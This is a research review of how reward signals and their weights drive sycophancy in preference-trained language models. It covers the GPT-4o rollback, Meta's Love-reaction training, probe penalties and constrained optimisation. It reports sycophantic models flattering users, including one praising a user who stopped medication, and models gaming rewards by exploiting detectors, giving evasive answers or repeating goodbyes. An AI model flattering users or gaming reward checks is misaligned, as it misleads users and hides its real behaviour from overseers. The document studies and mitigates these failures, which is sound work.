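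The most important difference is probably where the preferences come from. Open recipes rely heavily on AI-generated preferences, and an AI judge doesn't have the user's personal stake in being right. Commercial developers may also use choices and clicks from the people who receive the answers, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's reward. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up may be rewarding the reply for taking their side. Of the three public datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to such user feedback, and its voters showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. The results for the open models are therefore weak evidence of what happens when developers train on such votes at scale.

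Human preferences may also have influenced the open models before their own preference tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had already gone through preference tuning, wrote a sizable part of the supervised fine-tuning data. A small model that copies their answers could pick up sycophancy that raters had rewarded in the frontier models. As a first check, Yang and colleagues measured a separate dataset of human preferences on the sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than either the supervised or the preference data. This result counts somewhat against the idea, but it relies on the same doubtful direction and covers only one dataset.

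Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy comes from earlier stages, developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. But developers also choose the raters, write their instructions and decide which clicks to count. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that these choices can matter a good deal, so developers may be partly responsible even for sycophancy learned from preferences.

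A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts and pairs of replies, changing only who judged the replies. One copy could learn from the users who wrote the prompts, another from paid raters with no stake in the beliefs expressed in them, and a third from an AI judge. Repeating the test with a starting model that had never learned from the answers of preference-tuned models would also show how much sycophancy comes from imitating those answers. Companies that already collect both clicks and paid ratings are best placed to run it.

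## How the weights decide whether sycophancy rises or falls

Whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on how the reward scores the answers the model already gives, and on how strongly training favours high scores. Shapira and colleagues derived the exact condition for an increase under the idealised training described earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward).

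They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for each prompt,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov( A, exp(β · r) ) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(β · r) over the same answers. Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than the rest. With p as the starting rate of agreement, the formula becomes

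change = p(1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(β · r) among agreeing answers and corrections. For the earlier rice example, with a one-point lead and β = 1, the formula gives 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, which matches the rise from 20% to 40%.

When the model is already sure of its answer, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but it does so only if the pressure is weak. With the same one-point lead, a model that agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 2.7% of the time when β = 1 and 60% of the time when β = 5.

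### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change in agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of corrections)

The difference in brackets is the reward gap. Under weak pressure, its sign alone determines whether agreement rises or falls.

Under strong pressure, the average reward gap can be a poor guide to whether sycophancy rises or falls, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high rewards. For example, if every correction scores 1 point, while 5% of the agreeing answers score 3 and the other 95% score 0, the reward gap is −0.85, which favours correction. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, training with β = 1 lowers that to 24%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 55%. Nearly all of that 55% consists of the high-scoring agreeing answers, which made up only 1.5%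 of the starting model's output. Shapira and colleagues work through the opposite case, in which a few highly rewarded corrections turn an initial rise in agreement into a fall.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula, with the answer's rank in place of its exponentiated reward. In the same example, agreement falls to 11% when N is 2 and rises to 62% when N is 64. A developer who tested the reward only under weak optimization, such as when N is 2, would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

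### Where the reward gap comes from

In the idealised theory, the gap comes entirely from mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correction. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. Collecting data on both sides of a debate doesn't remove the gap, because raters may favour whichever side the user has taken.

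The average log-odds of agreement winning can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might be mildly worded and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant flattery and loses 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds, and so the reward gap, is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible no matter how often agreement wins.

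A negative gap of this kind does little to prevent sycophancy. The mild answers still score about 0.41 above the corrections, so training with β = 1 raises agreement from 30% to 37%. Blatant flattery almost disappears, but mild flattery becomes more common. The weak-pressure rule predicts the right direction here only while β is below about 0.1.

Real reward models don't fit raters' choices exactly. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the average log-odds in favour of agreement exceed

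ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and both the true and the predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time. They also construct a case below the threshold in which raters lean towards agreement and the fitted reward leans the other way.

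Comparisons that have nothing to do with agreement may also affect sycophancy, because the same network parameters produce every answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew with the number of randomly chosen comparisons used in training. The full effect required at least 75,000 comparisons, which was less than 30% of the dataset. This suggests that many comparisons each contribute a little to the effect, so filtering out the mixed pairs that favour agreement might not remove it. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about reward gaps.

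### Measured gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions from SycophancyEval in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they sampled 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with one to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

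The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so these rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gaps predicted behaviour by using best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This partly follows from the method, because they used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers. But they had measured the gaps on answers written to specification by other models, so the result does show that the gaps carry over to a new model's ordinary answers.

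A version of the model also trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version across all the prompts. This fits the theory less well. Shapira and colleagues used an existing public checkpoint rather than training one against a reward they had measured, so the increase may have had another cause.

The measured gaps may also partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces a more encouraging tone, which a reward model may score higher regardless of content, and the comparison didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

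The theorems assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement from the theorems but didn't train a model with it.

### Adding up the gaps of several signals

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single reward. The extension to several weighted signals is this report's own arithmetic. Because covariance is linear, a reward of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … changes agreement under weak pressure by approximately

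β · p(1 − p) · ( w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … )

where Δₖ is the reward gap of signal k by itself. Each signal contributes its weight times its own gap.

Take an accuracy signal with a gap of −1 and an approval signal, such as one trained on users' clicks, with a gap of +1.5. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the total gap is

−(1 − w) + 1.5w = −1 + 2.5w

which changes sign at w = 0.4. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the false belief if it starts at 30% and all answers of the same kind earn the same reward:

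| Weight on approval | Total gap | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.5 | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.35 | −0.125 | 27% | 25% | 19% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.45 | +0.125 | 33% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.60 | +0.5 | 41% | 54% | 84% |

The weights determine whether sycophancy rises or falls, and β determines how far the model moves in that direction. Near the threshold, moving a tenth of the total weight from accuracy to approval turns a reward that reduces sycophancy into one that increases it. At low β, the developers might not notice the change, because rates of 27% and 33% are hard to tell apart in a small test.

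The threshold also depends on the kind of prompt. If a user asks for advice and there is no fact to check, the accuracy signal may score agreement and disagreement equally, and then any positive weight on approval favours agreement. With w = 0.2 and β = 2, training would cut agreement with factual errors to 14% but raise unwarranted agreement on these advice prompts from 30% to 44%, an increase that a developer who tested only factual questions would miss.

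Adding up the gaps works only under weak pressure, or when all answers of the same kind earn the same reward. Otherwise, the result also depends on whether the signals give high scores to the same answers. Suppose two signals, each with a weight of 1, give every correction 0, half the agreeing answers +1 and the other half −1, so both gaps are zero. If both signals give +1 to the same half, training with β = 1 raises agreement from 30% to 62%, because some agreeing answers score +2. If they give +1 to opposite halves, every answer scores 0 and agreement stays at 30%. Developers who know only each signal's average gap can't tell these cases apart.

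### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real-world case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's fullest account of it is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and acknowledges that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

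The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI found that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

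OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it launched the model based on the users' response.

That A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model to earn better feedback. A favourable result could mean that the answers had improved or that the model had learned to please people.

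The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

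Most of these are cases of social sycophancy, which an accuracy signal may do little to detect. The new signal may also have come from the people most likely to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, which fits the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier.

OpenAI's explanation leaves open whether any signal rewarded sycophancy overall. A weaker primary signal would have been enough to make the update more sycophantic than its predecessor. If the model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, a primary signal with a gap of −1 and β = 2 reduces that to 5%, while halving the signal's influence reduces it only to 14%. Training still reduces sycophancy, but the new model is more than twice as sycophantic as the last one. But if the thumbs-up signal was strong enough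 to make the total gap positive, training would have raised sycophancy above its starting level.

By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless individually can have a large combined effect. If three new signals each have a weighted gap of +0.4, adding any one of them to the primary signal raises final agreement from 5% to 11%. Adding all three raises it to 39%, whereas tripling the individual increase would give only about 23%. Some of OpenAI's changes weren't reward signals, so this example illustrates the general problem and doesn't reconstruct what happened.

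OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights, sycophancy figures from before and after the update, or results from retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the sycophancy went away. It called its explanation an early assessment. Rolling back the whole update removed every suspected cause at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one mattered.

Georgetown Law interprets the incident as OpenAI giving more weight to user satisfaction at the expense of helpful answers. That is plausible, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But in its fuller account, OpenAI mentions only a new signal and doesn't give the weight of that signal or any other. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI reported that changing the system prompt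 quickly reduced much of the harm, so the reward may not have been the only cause.

Georgetown Law's broader criticism is that outsiders can't check OpenAI's fixes. Three months after the incident, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of them and had not arranged for independent verification. In its brief, Georgetown Law asks which parameters and training data OpenAI changed, and how it tested the result. OpenAI's longer account lists six improvements to testing, launch decisions and communication, including sycophancy tests before launch and a commitment to block launches over behavioural problems. OpenAI doesn't say there whether thumbs-up data would stay in the reward, or with what weight. It later added a reward that targets sycophancy directly.

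### Experiments that vary the weights

No published experiment appears to have increased the weight on user approval relative to accuracy and measured the effect on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the wording of judges' rubrics rather than numerical weights. A second study varied the weight on approval but did not measure sycophancy, and a third measured sycophancy while varying the weights on signals unrelated to approval.

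Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the closest published parallel to the GPT-4o update. They worked at Meta, where users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart emoji called a Love reaction. Users do this for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive one, and then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on Love differed. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, they found:

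| Weight on Love | Love reactions, relative to no weight | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, not from the live test. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for both positive weights. The Love model sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request.

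The models trained on Love reactions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give Love reactions at the end of a conversation, and when this signal had the highest weight, the model learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even in reply to gibberish. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there would be little for an accuracy signal to measure.

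None of this shows that the models agreed with more false beliefs. Users also gave Love reactions to factual answers they thought were correct, so a higher weight on Love could have improved some answers. But a 28% increase raised Love reactions only from about 0.100% of replies to 0.128%, and training for more of them changed the model's tone for everyone.

The weights also worked differently from those in the approval example. They controlled how much of the training used each reward, because Han and colleagues gave each reward its own prompts. Answers to the Love prompts received no helpfulness or safety score, so there was no penalty for an answer that was merely charming. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when helpfulness is high, which is the gate described earlier.

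Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did vary reward weights and measure sycophancy. Their model, SmolLM3-3B, answers true/false questions after the user has stated an opinion. For each question the model writes 64 responses, and each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". Three scores can enter the reward:

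- an information score, which is high when an answer is more common in the group than the group's predictions implied;
- a prediction score, which is high when a response's prediction is close to the group's actual split;
- a correctness score, which uses the right answer.

The first two need no answer key. They come from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest answers from survey respondents when nobody can check them. The idea is that an answer people give only to please the user should not be more common than predicted once the predictions account for it.

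Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer. Before training it was 23%. With an ordinary prompt that asked only for an answer, the six sets of weights had these effects:

| Information | Prediction | Correctness | Change in sycophancy (points) | Change in accuracy when the user states an opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
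| 1 | 0 | 0 | +24.5 | −29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −14.0 | +12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −19.0 | +13 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −21.0 | +16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −13.6 | +11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −18.0 | +17 |

Changing only the weights turned a large reduction in sycophancy into a large increase. The reversal happened somewhere between a 2:1 mix and no prediction score, but Mytsyk and colleagues tested no weights in that range. They trained each version once and tested it on 100 questions, so the smaller differences between the other five rows may be noise.

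The result also shows that adding up gaps can fail to predict whether sycophancy rises or falls. According to Mytsyk and colleagues' analysis, honest and sycophantic answers earn the same prediction score on average, so by the linear rule that score shouldn't affect the direction, but removing it reversed the direction. The information score depends on the group's predictions, and without the prediction score nothing keeps those predictions accurate, so the information score can start to favour the user's view during training. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed reward, but this reward changes along with the model.

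It is also unclear why the prediction score worked on its own, since it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the wording of the training prompt may have discouraged agreement, but they didn't test this. The equal mix also failed to reduce sycophancy on the same true/false questions in three of the four other small models, at least with the ordinary prompt. Those models started from different levels of sycophancy, and one changed its answer only 10% of the time to begin with.

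Counting changed answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such rates mix up how far a user's claim moves a model with how certain the model was of its answer, and that later training mostly affects certainty. A model could therefore change its answers less often because it had become more certain, while giving the user's opinion as much weight as before. Mytsyk and colleagues ran into an extreme version of this problem when they used the training prompt instead of the ordinary one. The version trained only on the information score appeared much less sycophantic because it gave the same answer to almost every question.

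## Separate reward terms, penalties and vetoes against sycophancy

Developers whose reward favours agreement can add a signal that measures sycophancy, as well as reweighting the signals they already have. The simplest version subtracts points whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, but it is hard to decide how many points to subtract.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic while changing the trained policy as little as possible. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the corrected reward is

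r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

where A is again 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for corrections, and

λ(x) = max( 0, (1/β) · log( M_agree / M_correct ) )

M_agree and M_correct are the same averages of exp(β · r) as before. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts them back to points of reward, so λ is the lead that agreeing answers have at that level of optimisation pressure. If they have no lead, λ is zero and the reward doesn't change.

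In the rice example, every apology earns one point more than a correction, so λ is 1 at any β and the model still gives in 20% of the time. When rewards vary among answers of the same kind, λ depends on β. In the earlier example where a few agreeing answers outscore every correction, λ is 0 for β = 1, 0.53 for β = 2 and 1.40 for β = 5. If developers set the penalty at 0.53 and then trained with β = 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 97%.

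The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change which agreeing answers training favours. In the same example with β = 2, agreement stays at 30%, but the share of agreeing answers that are high-scoring rises from 5% before training to more than 95% after. If those answers score well because they are persuasive, users could be worse off even though the agreement rate hasn't changed.

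The guarantee is also modest because it only keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. It would not have removed the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference tuning.

Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, chosen so that agreement doesn't rise on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls enough on others. Suppose two prompts are equally common, the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on both, and agreeing earns two points more reward than disagreeing on the first prompt but the same reward on the second. With β = 1, a penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

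Both versions need a detector that can tell whether an answer endorses the user's belief, and a way to know whether that belief is false. Users often imply their beliefs, and neutral answers can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsements. If the detector makes systematic errors, the model will tend to learn to exploit them during training. Mistaking a true belief for a false one also makes the model less likely to agree with a user who is right. If a model rightly agrees with a user 90% of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral, a mistaken penalty of one point with β = 2 would reduce the agreement rate to 55%.

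### Finding sycophancy inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a detector from the reward model's own internal activity. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to separate sycophantic answers from others. The probe gives each answer a score S, and the new reward is

R_new = R − λ · S

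Papadatos and Freedman had about 400 labelled examples for their probe. The first set were opinion questions where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic, but a probe trained only on these penalised all agreement. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when the user was wrong and the assistant agreed. The other examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly using activations from the sixteenth layer of one reward model.

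They chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across answers to the same prompt was three quarters of the original reward's. If the two signals are uncorrelated, the earlier formula for effective weights gives a correlation with the total of 0.8 for the original reward and 0.6 for the penalty.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty using best-of-N selection on comments about poems, with N up to 32. They measured how often a comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, and subtracted how often it became more positive when the user disliked it. A larger gap means the user's opinion has more influence. As N rose, the gap grew with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and AI-generated preferences, but shrank when the penalty was added.

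Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, gave a different result. Selecting answers with its ordinary reward lowered sycophancy, and adding the penalty lowered it further. But Starling-LM, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning using this reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from, in a comparison that covered only 100 poems.

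Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human raters' bias or been too small to learn that raters like flattery. The first explanation fits earlier evidence that the source of preference data matters, although the model that produced Starling's preference data was itself sycophantic.

The poem results probably show the penalty at its best, since the probe had trained on similar comments. The non-sycophantic comments in that training set were neutral, so the penalty may have favoured lukewarm feedback on good and bad poems alike. The test measured only how much the user's opinion influenced the feedback, not its quality. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't train a policy against the new reward. Doing so would have given the model more opportunity to find answers that the probe misjudged.

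Another approach removes a direction from the reward model's activity instead of subtracting a separate score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models, including some of the best available. They averaged the final-layer activations for answers with a feature and for answers without it, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each answer's activations h before the model computed its reward:

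h_new = h − (p · h) p

This is similar to the probe penalty. If the reward is a linear function of the final activations, w · h, removing p subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from it. Here p · h is the answer's score on a probe, and w · p takes the place of λ. Developers can choose λ freely, but w · p depends on how much the reward model already relies on that direction. Removing the direction can stop the reward model from using it, but can't make the reward penalise sycophancy.

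The method reduced biases related to answer length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general reward-model benchmark. Fein and colleagues class sycophancy among the biases that are hard to correct this simply. They think this may be because unwanted features in preference data are entangled with signs of quality and with each other, so removing one direction can shift the bias elsewhere. Warmth, confidence and agreement often occur together, so a reward model that can't use one of them may still favour sycophantic answers by rewarding the other two.

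That makes it less likely that one direction found on a few hundred examples will detect sycophancy in general. It doesn't contradict the poem experiment, which used an adjustable penalty, different reward models and a narrower test.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't show how much of the drop came from the sycophancy reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

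### Five terms for five loopholes

A single sycophancy score doesn't specify what the model should do instead of agreeing, so the model could ignore the evidence, refuse to take a position or contradict everyone. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward with separate terms to prevent such behavior.

They built 800 groups of prompts in mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion. Each group has a question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. In one example, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage reports that recipients in a Finnish trial kept working, and the other reports that such programmes reduce the supply of labour. The user then states an opinion as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The opinion is always the same, so half of the prompts contain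 evidence against it.

For each passage, the starting model also answers without any pressure from the user, and these answers serve as references. A separate language model estimates how likely a new answer is to imply the reference answer, contradict it or do neither. Most of the reward comes from these probabilities.

The table gives the five terms and what happened when Mohsin and colleagues removed each one while training Llama 3.1 8B:

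| Term | What it does | Loophole it closes | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards answers that don't contradict the reference | Giving in to an authority | Shift between low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | Rewards answers that imply the reference | Ignoring the evidence | Faithfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | Rewards siding with evidence that opposes the user | Saying nothing definite | Contrast between answers to opposite evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24 |
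| Agreement penalty | Subtracts points for hedging or implying the user's opinion | Vague agreement | Agreement score rose from 0 to 0.29 |
| Factual correctness | Rewards answers that imply the reference, in mathematics and physics only | Factual errors | Faithfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.15 |

The first term doesn't reward stubbornness, because the reference changes with the evidence. A model that supports basic income after reading about the Finnish trial should oppose it after reading the other passage, whoever the user claims to be.

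Mohsin and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, then trained the model with GRPO. In an early version of the GRPO stage, the model collapsed into giving very short, evasive answers that all earned similar rewards. They stabilised training with a minimum length and a stronger KL penalty. Skipping the supervised stage worsened results on all four of their main measures.

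Mohsin and colleagues used SycophancyEval, which they hadn't used in training, to compare five models before and after the full procedure. When the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in every model. Llama 3.1 8B still followed the user 55.0% of the time, down from 71.5%. Sycophancy in response to "Are you sure?" challenges fell by only 0 to 4 points, partly because the models rarely gave in to begin with. The tendency to praise work more when the user claimed to have written it fell by 2 to 7 points.

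These results are more informative than the ablations. Each ablation removed a reward term and then used the same language model to measure almost the same quantity, so a worse result was to be expected. The faithfulness measure is also ambiguous. The main text treats higher values as better, but when Mohsin and colleagues tested the measure on artificial answers, unconditional agreement scored 0.75 and perfect resistance scored 0.001. They conclude in the appendix that a higher value means less sensitivity to the evidence.

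The five terms aren't fully separate either. Context fidelity and factual correctness have the same formula, so on mathematics and physics questions the fifth term only adds weight to the second. Its reference is the starting model's answer, so if that answer is wrong, the term rewards the error.

Mohsin and colleagues still add the terms with fixed weights, which they chose by hand and don't report. These weights can determine whether the model agrees when it should. Suppose the evidence supports the user's opinion on basic income. An answer that follows the evidence earns full marks for context fidelity but also incurs the full agreement penalty, because it implies the user's opinion. A neutral answer that avoids the listed hedging phrases gets neither the marks nor the penalty. Both answers keep their points for pressure resistance, so the one that justifiably agrees scores higher only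 if context fidelity has more weight than the agreement penalty.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that ordinary rewards fail because they merge different kinds of sycophancy into one number, but their own reward is also one number by the time GRPO uses it. It differs from ordinary rewards in the information it includes, particularly comparisons between answers given with and without pressure. The researchers didn't train a model on the same prompts with a conventional reward model, so the improvement may come more from the paired data than from the number of reward terms.

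The benefit was limited to some kinds of sycophancy. On ELEPHANT, emotional validation and avoidance of direct advice fell by 11 to 18 points, but the models accepted questionable premises as often as before and didn't improve on moral questions. In another test, where users stressed how much effort they had put into an opinion, the trained model did very slightly worse than the original. The training prompts had pressured the model only with claims of authority.

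### Limits that adjust their own weights

Developers who don't want to guess a weight can set a limit instead. They might ask for the highest possible reward, provided that the model agrees with no more than 10% of users' false beliefs. Training then adjusts the penalty until the model meets the limit:

λ_new = max( 0, λ + η · (measured agreement − limit) )

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while agreement is above the limit and falls when agreement drops below it. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is a multiplier of this kind, with the starting model's rate of agreement as the limit.

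Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing adds one point of reward, and β = 2. Without a penalty, training raises agreement to 76%. With a 10% limit on agreement and η = 2, the first adjustment sets λ to 1.32. If the policy fully adapts after each adjustment, agreement falls to 18%, then 14%, then 12%, and λ settles at about 1.67.

An adjustable multiplier is most useful when other parts of the reward change. If a new thumbs-up signal, like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update, raised the lead of agreeing answers from one point to two, agreement would rise from 10% to 45% under a fixed penalty of 1.67. An adjustable multiplier would increase by one point and bring agreement back to 10%.

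The best-known use of this method in language models is for safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then adjusted a multiplier on the cost while training the language model. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53% to about 2% on their test.

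Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied the idea to combined rewards. For each component, they estimated the score beyond which answers stopped improving, and used multipliers to keep training from pushing the score past that point. A limit like this on warmth would let a model be friendly without earning ever more reward for being friendlier. Neither paper tested sycophancy.

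A limit such as "no more than 10%" is easier to explain than a weight of 1.67 because it describes the model's behaviour. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the average can hide large differences between prompts, as it did with the single penalty above. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until it outweighs the rest of the reward.

The method also controls only what the detector measures. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are blatant agreement, 20% are mild agreement and 70% are corrections, and the detector misses mild agreement. With the same one-point lead for all agreement and β = 2, the multiplier holds detected agreement at exactly 10%, but mild agreement rises to 61%. The model then agrees with the false belief 71% of the time, while its developers see a rate of 10%, which meets their target.

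### A veto for the people in the story

All these methods need some standard for when agreement is wrong, such as a fact or a passage of evidence. Requests for personal advice often have neither. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, replace that standard with the interests of the other people involved. Their method, PlurPO, works as follows:

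1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message and lists people whom the advice could affect. It keeps the three most relevant. For a researcher who asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, these are the authors of the papers, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten replies. It writes some of them normally and others from the viewpoint of an affected person or after retelling the story from someone else's perspective, because the normal replies might all side with the user.
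3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user's action or pushing back. It then plays each of the three people, and the user as well, and decides whether that person would accept the reply's stance or veto it.
4. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred answers, and replies that anyone vetoes become the rejected ones. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation, and the whole cycle repeats twice.

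The veto acts as a constraint, so three people's approval can't compensate for one person's objection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose it over combining the stakeholders' preferences because they wanted to avoid a tyranny of the majority. Unlike the max–min rule discussed earlier, a veto doesn't require people's scores to be on a common scale, because each person only accepts or rejects.

They trained four small models from different developers and tested them on four datasets. These figures appear to be averages over the four models, and the ideal value in every row is zero:

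| Test | What counts as an error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Endorsing the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit conflicts where the forum blamed the poster | Clearing the poster | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side in turn | Clearing both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| General requests for advice | Gap from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

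The endorsement rates in the first and last rows cover only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the action. On the harmful statements, Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed results, took an explicit stance on about 150 of 1,000 prompts before training and on 855 afterwards. Its explicit endorsements fell from about 80 to 24, and its explicit criticisms rose from about 73 to 831. Much of the change therefore came from prompts on which the model had previously taken no explicit stance. Replies that endorsed the action implicitly, for instance by building advice on it, fell from roughly 52% to 4%.

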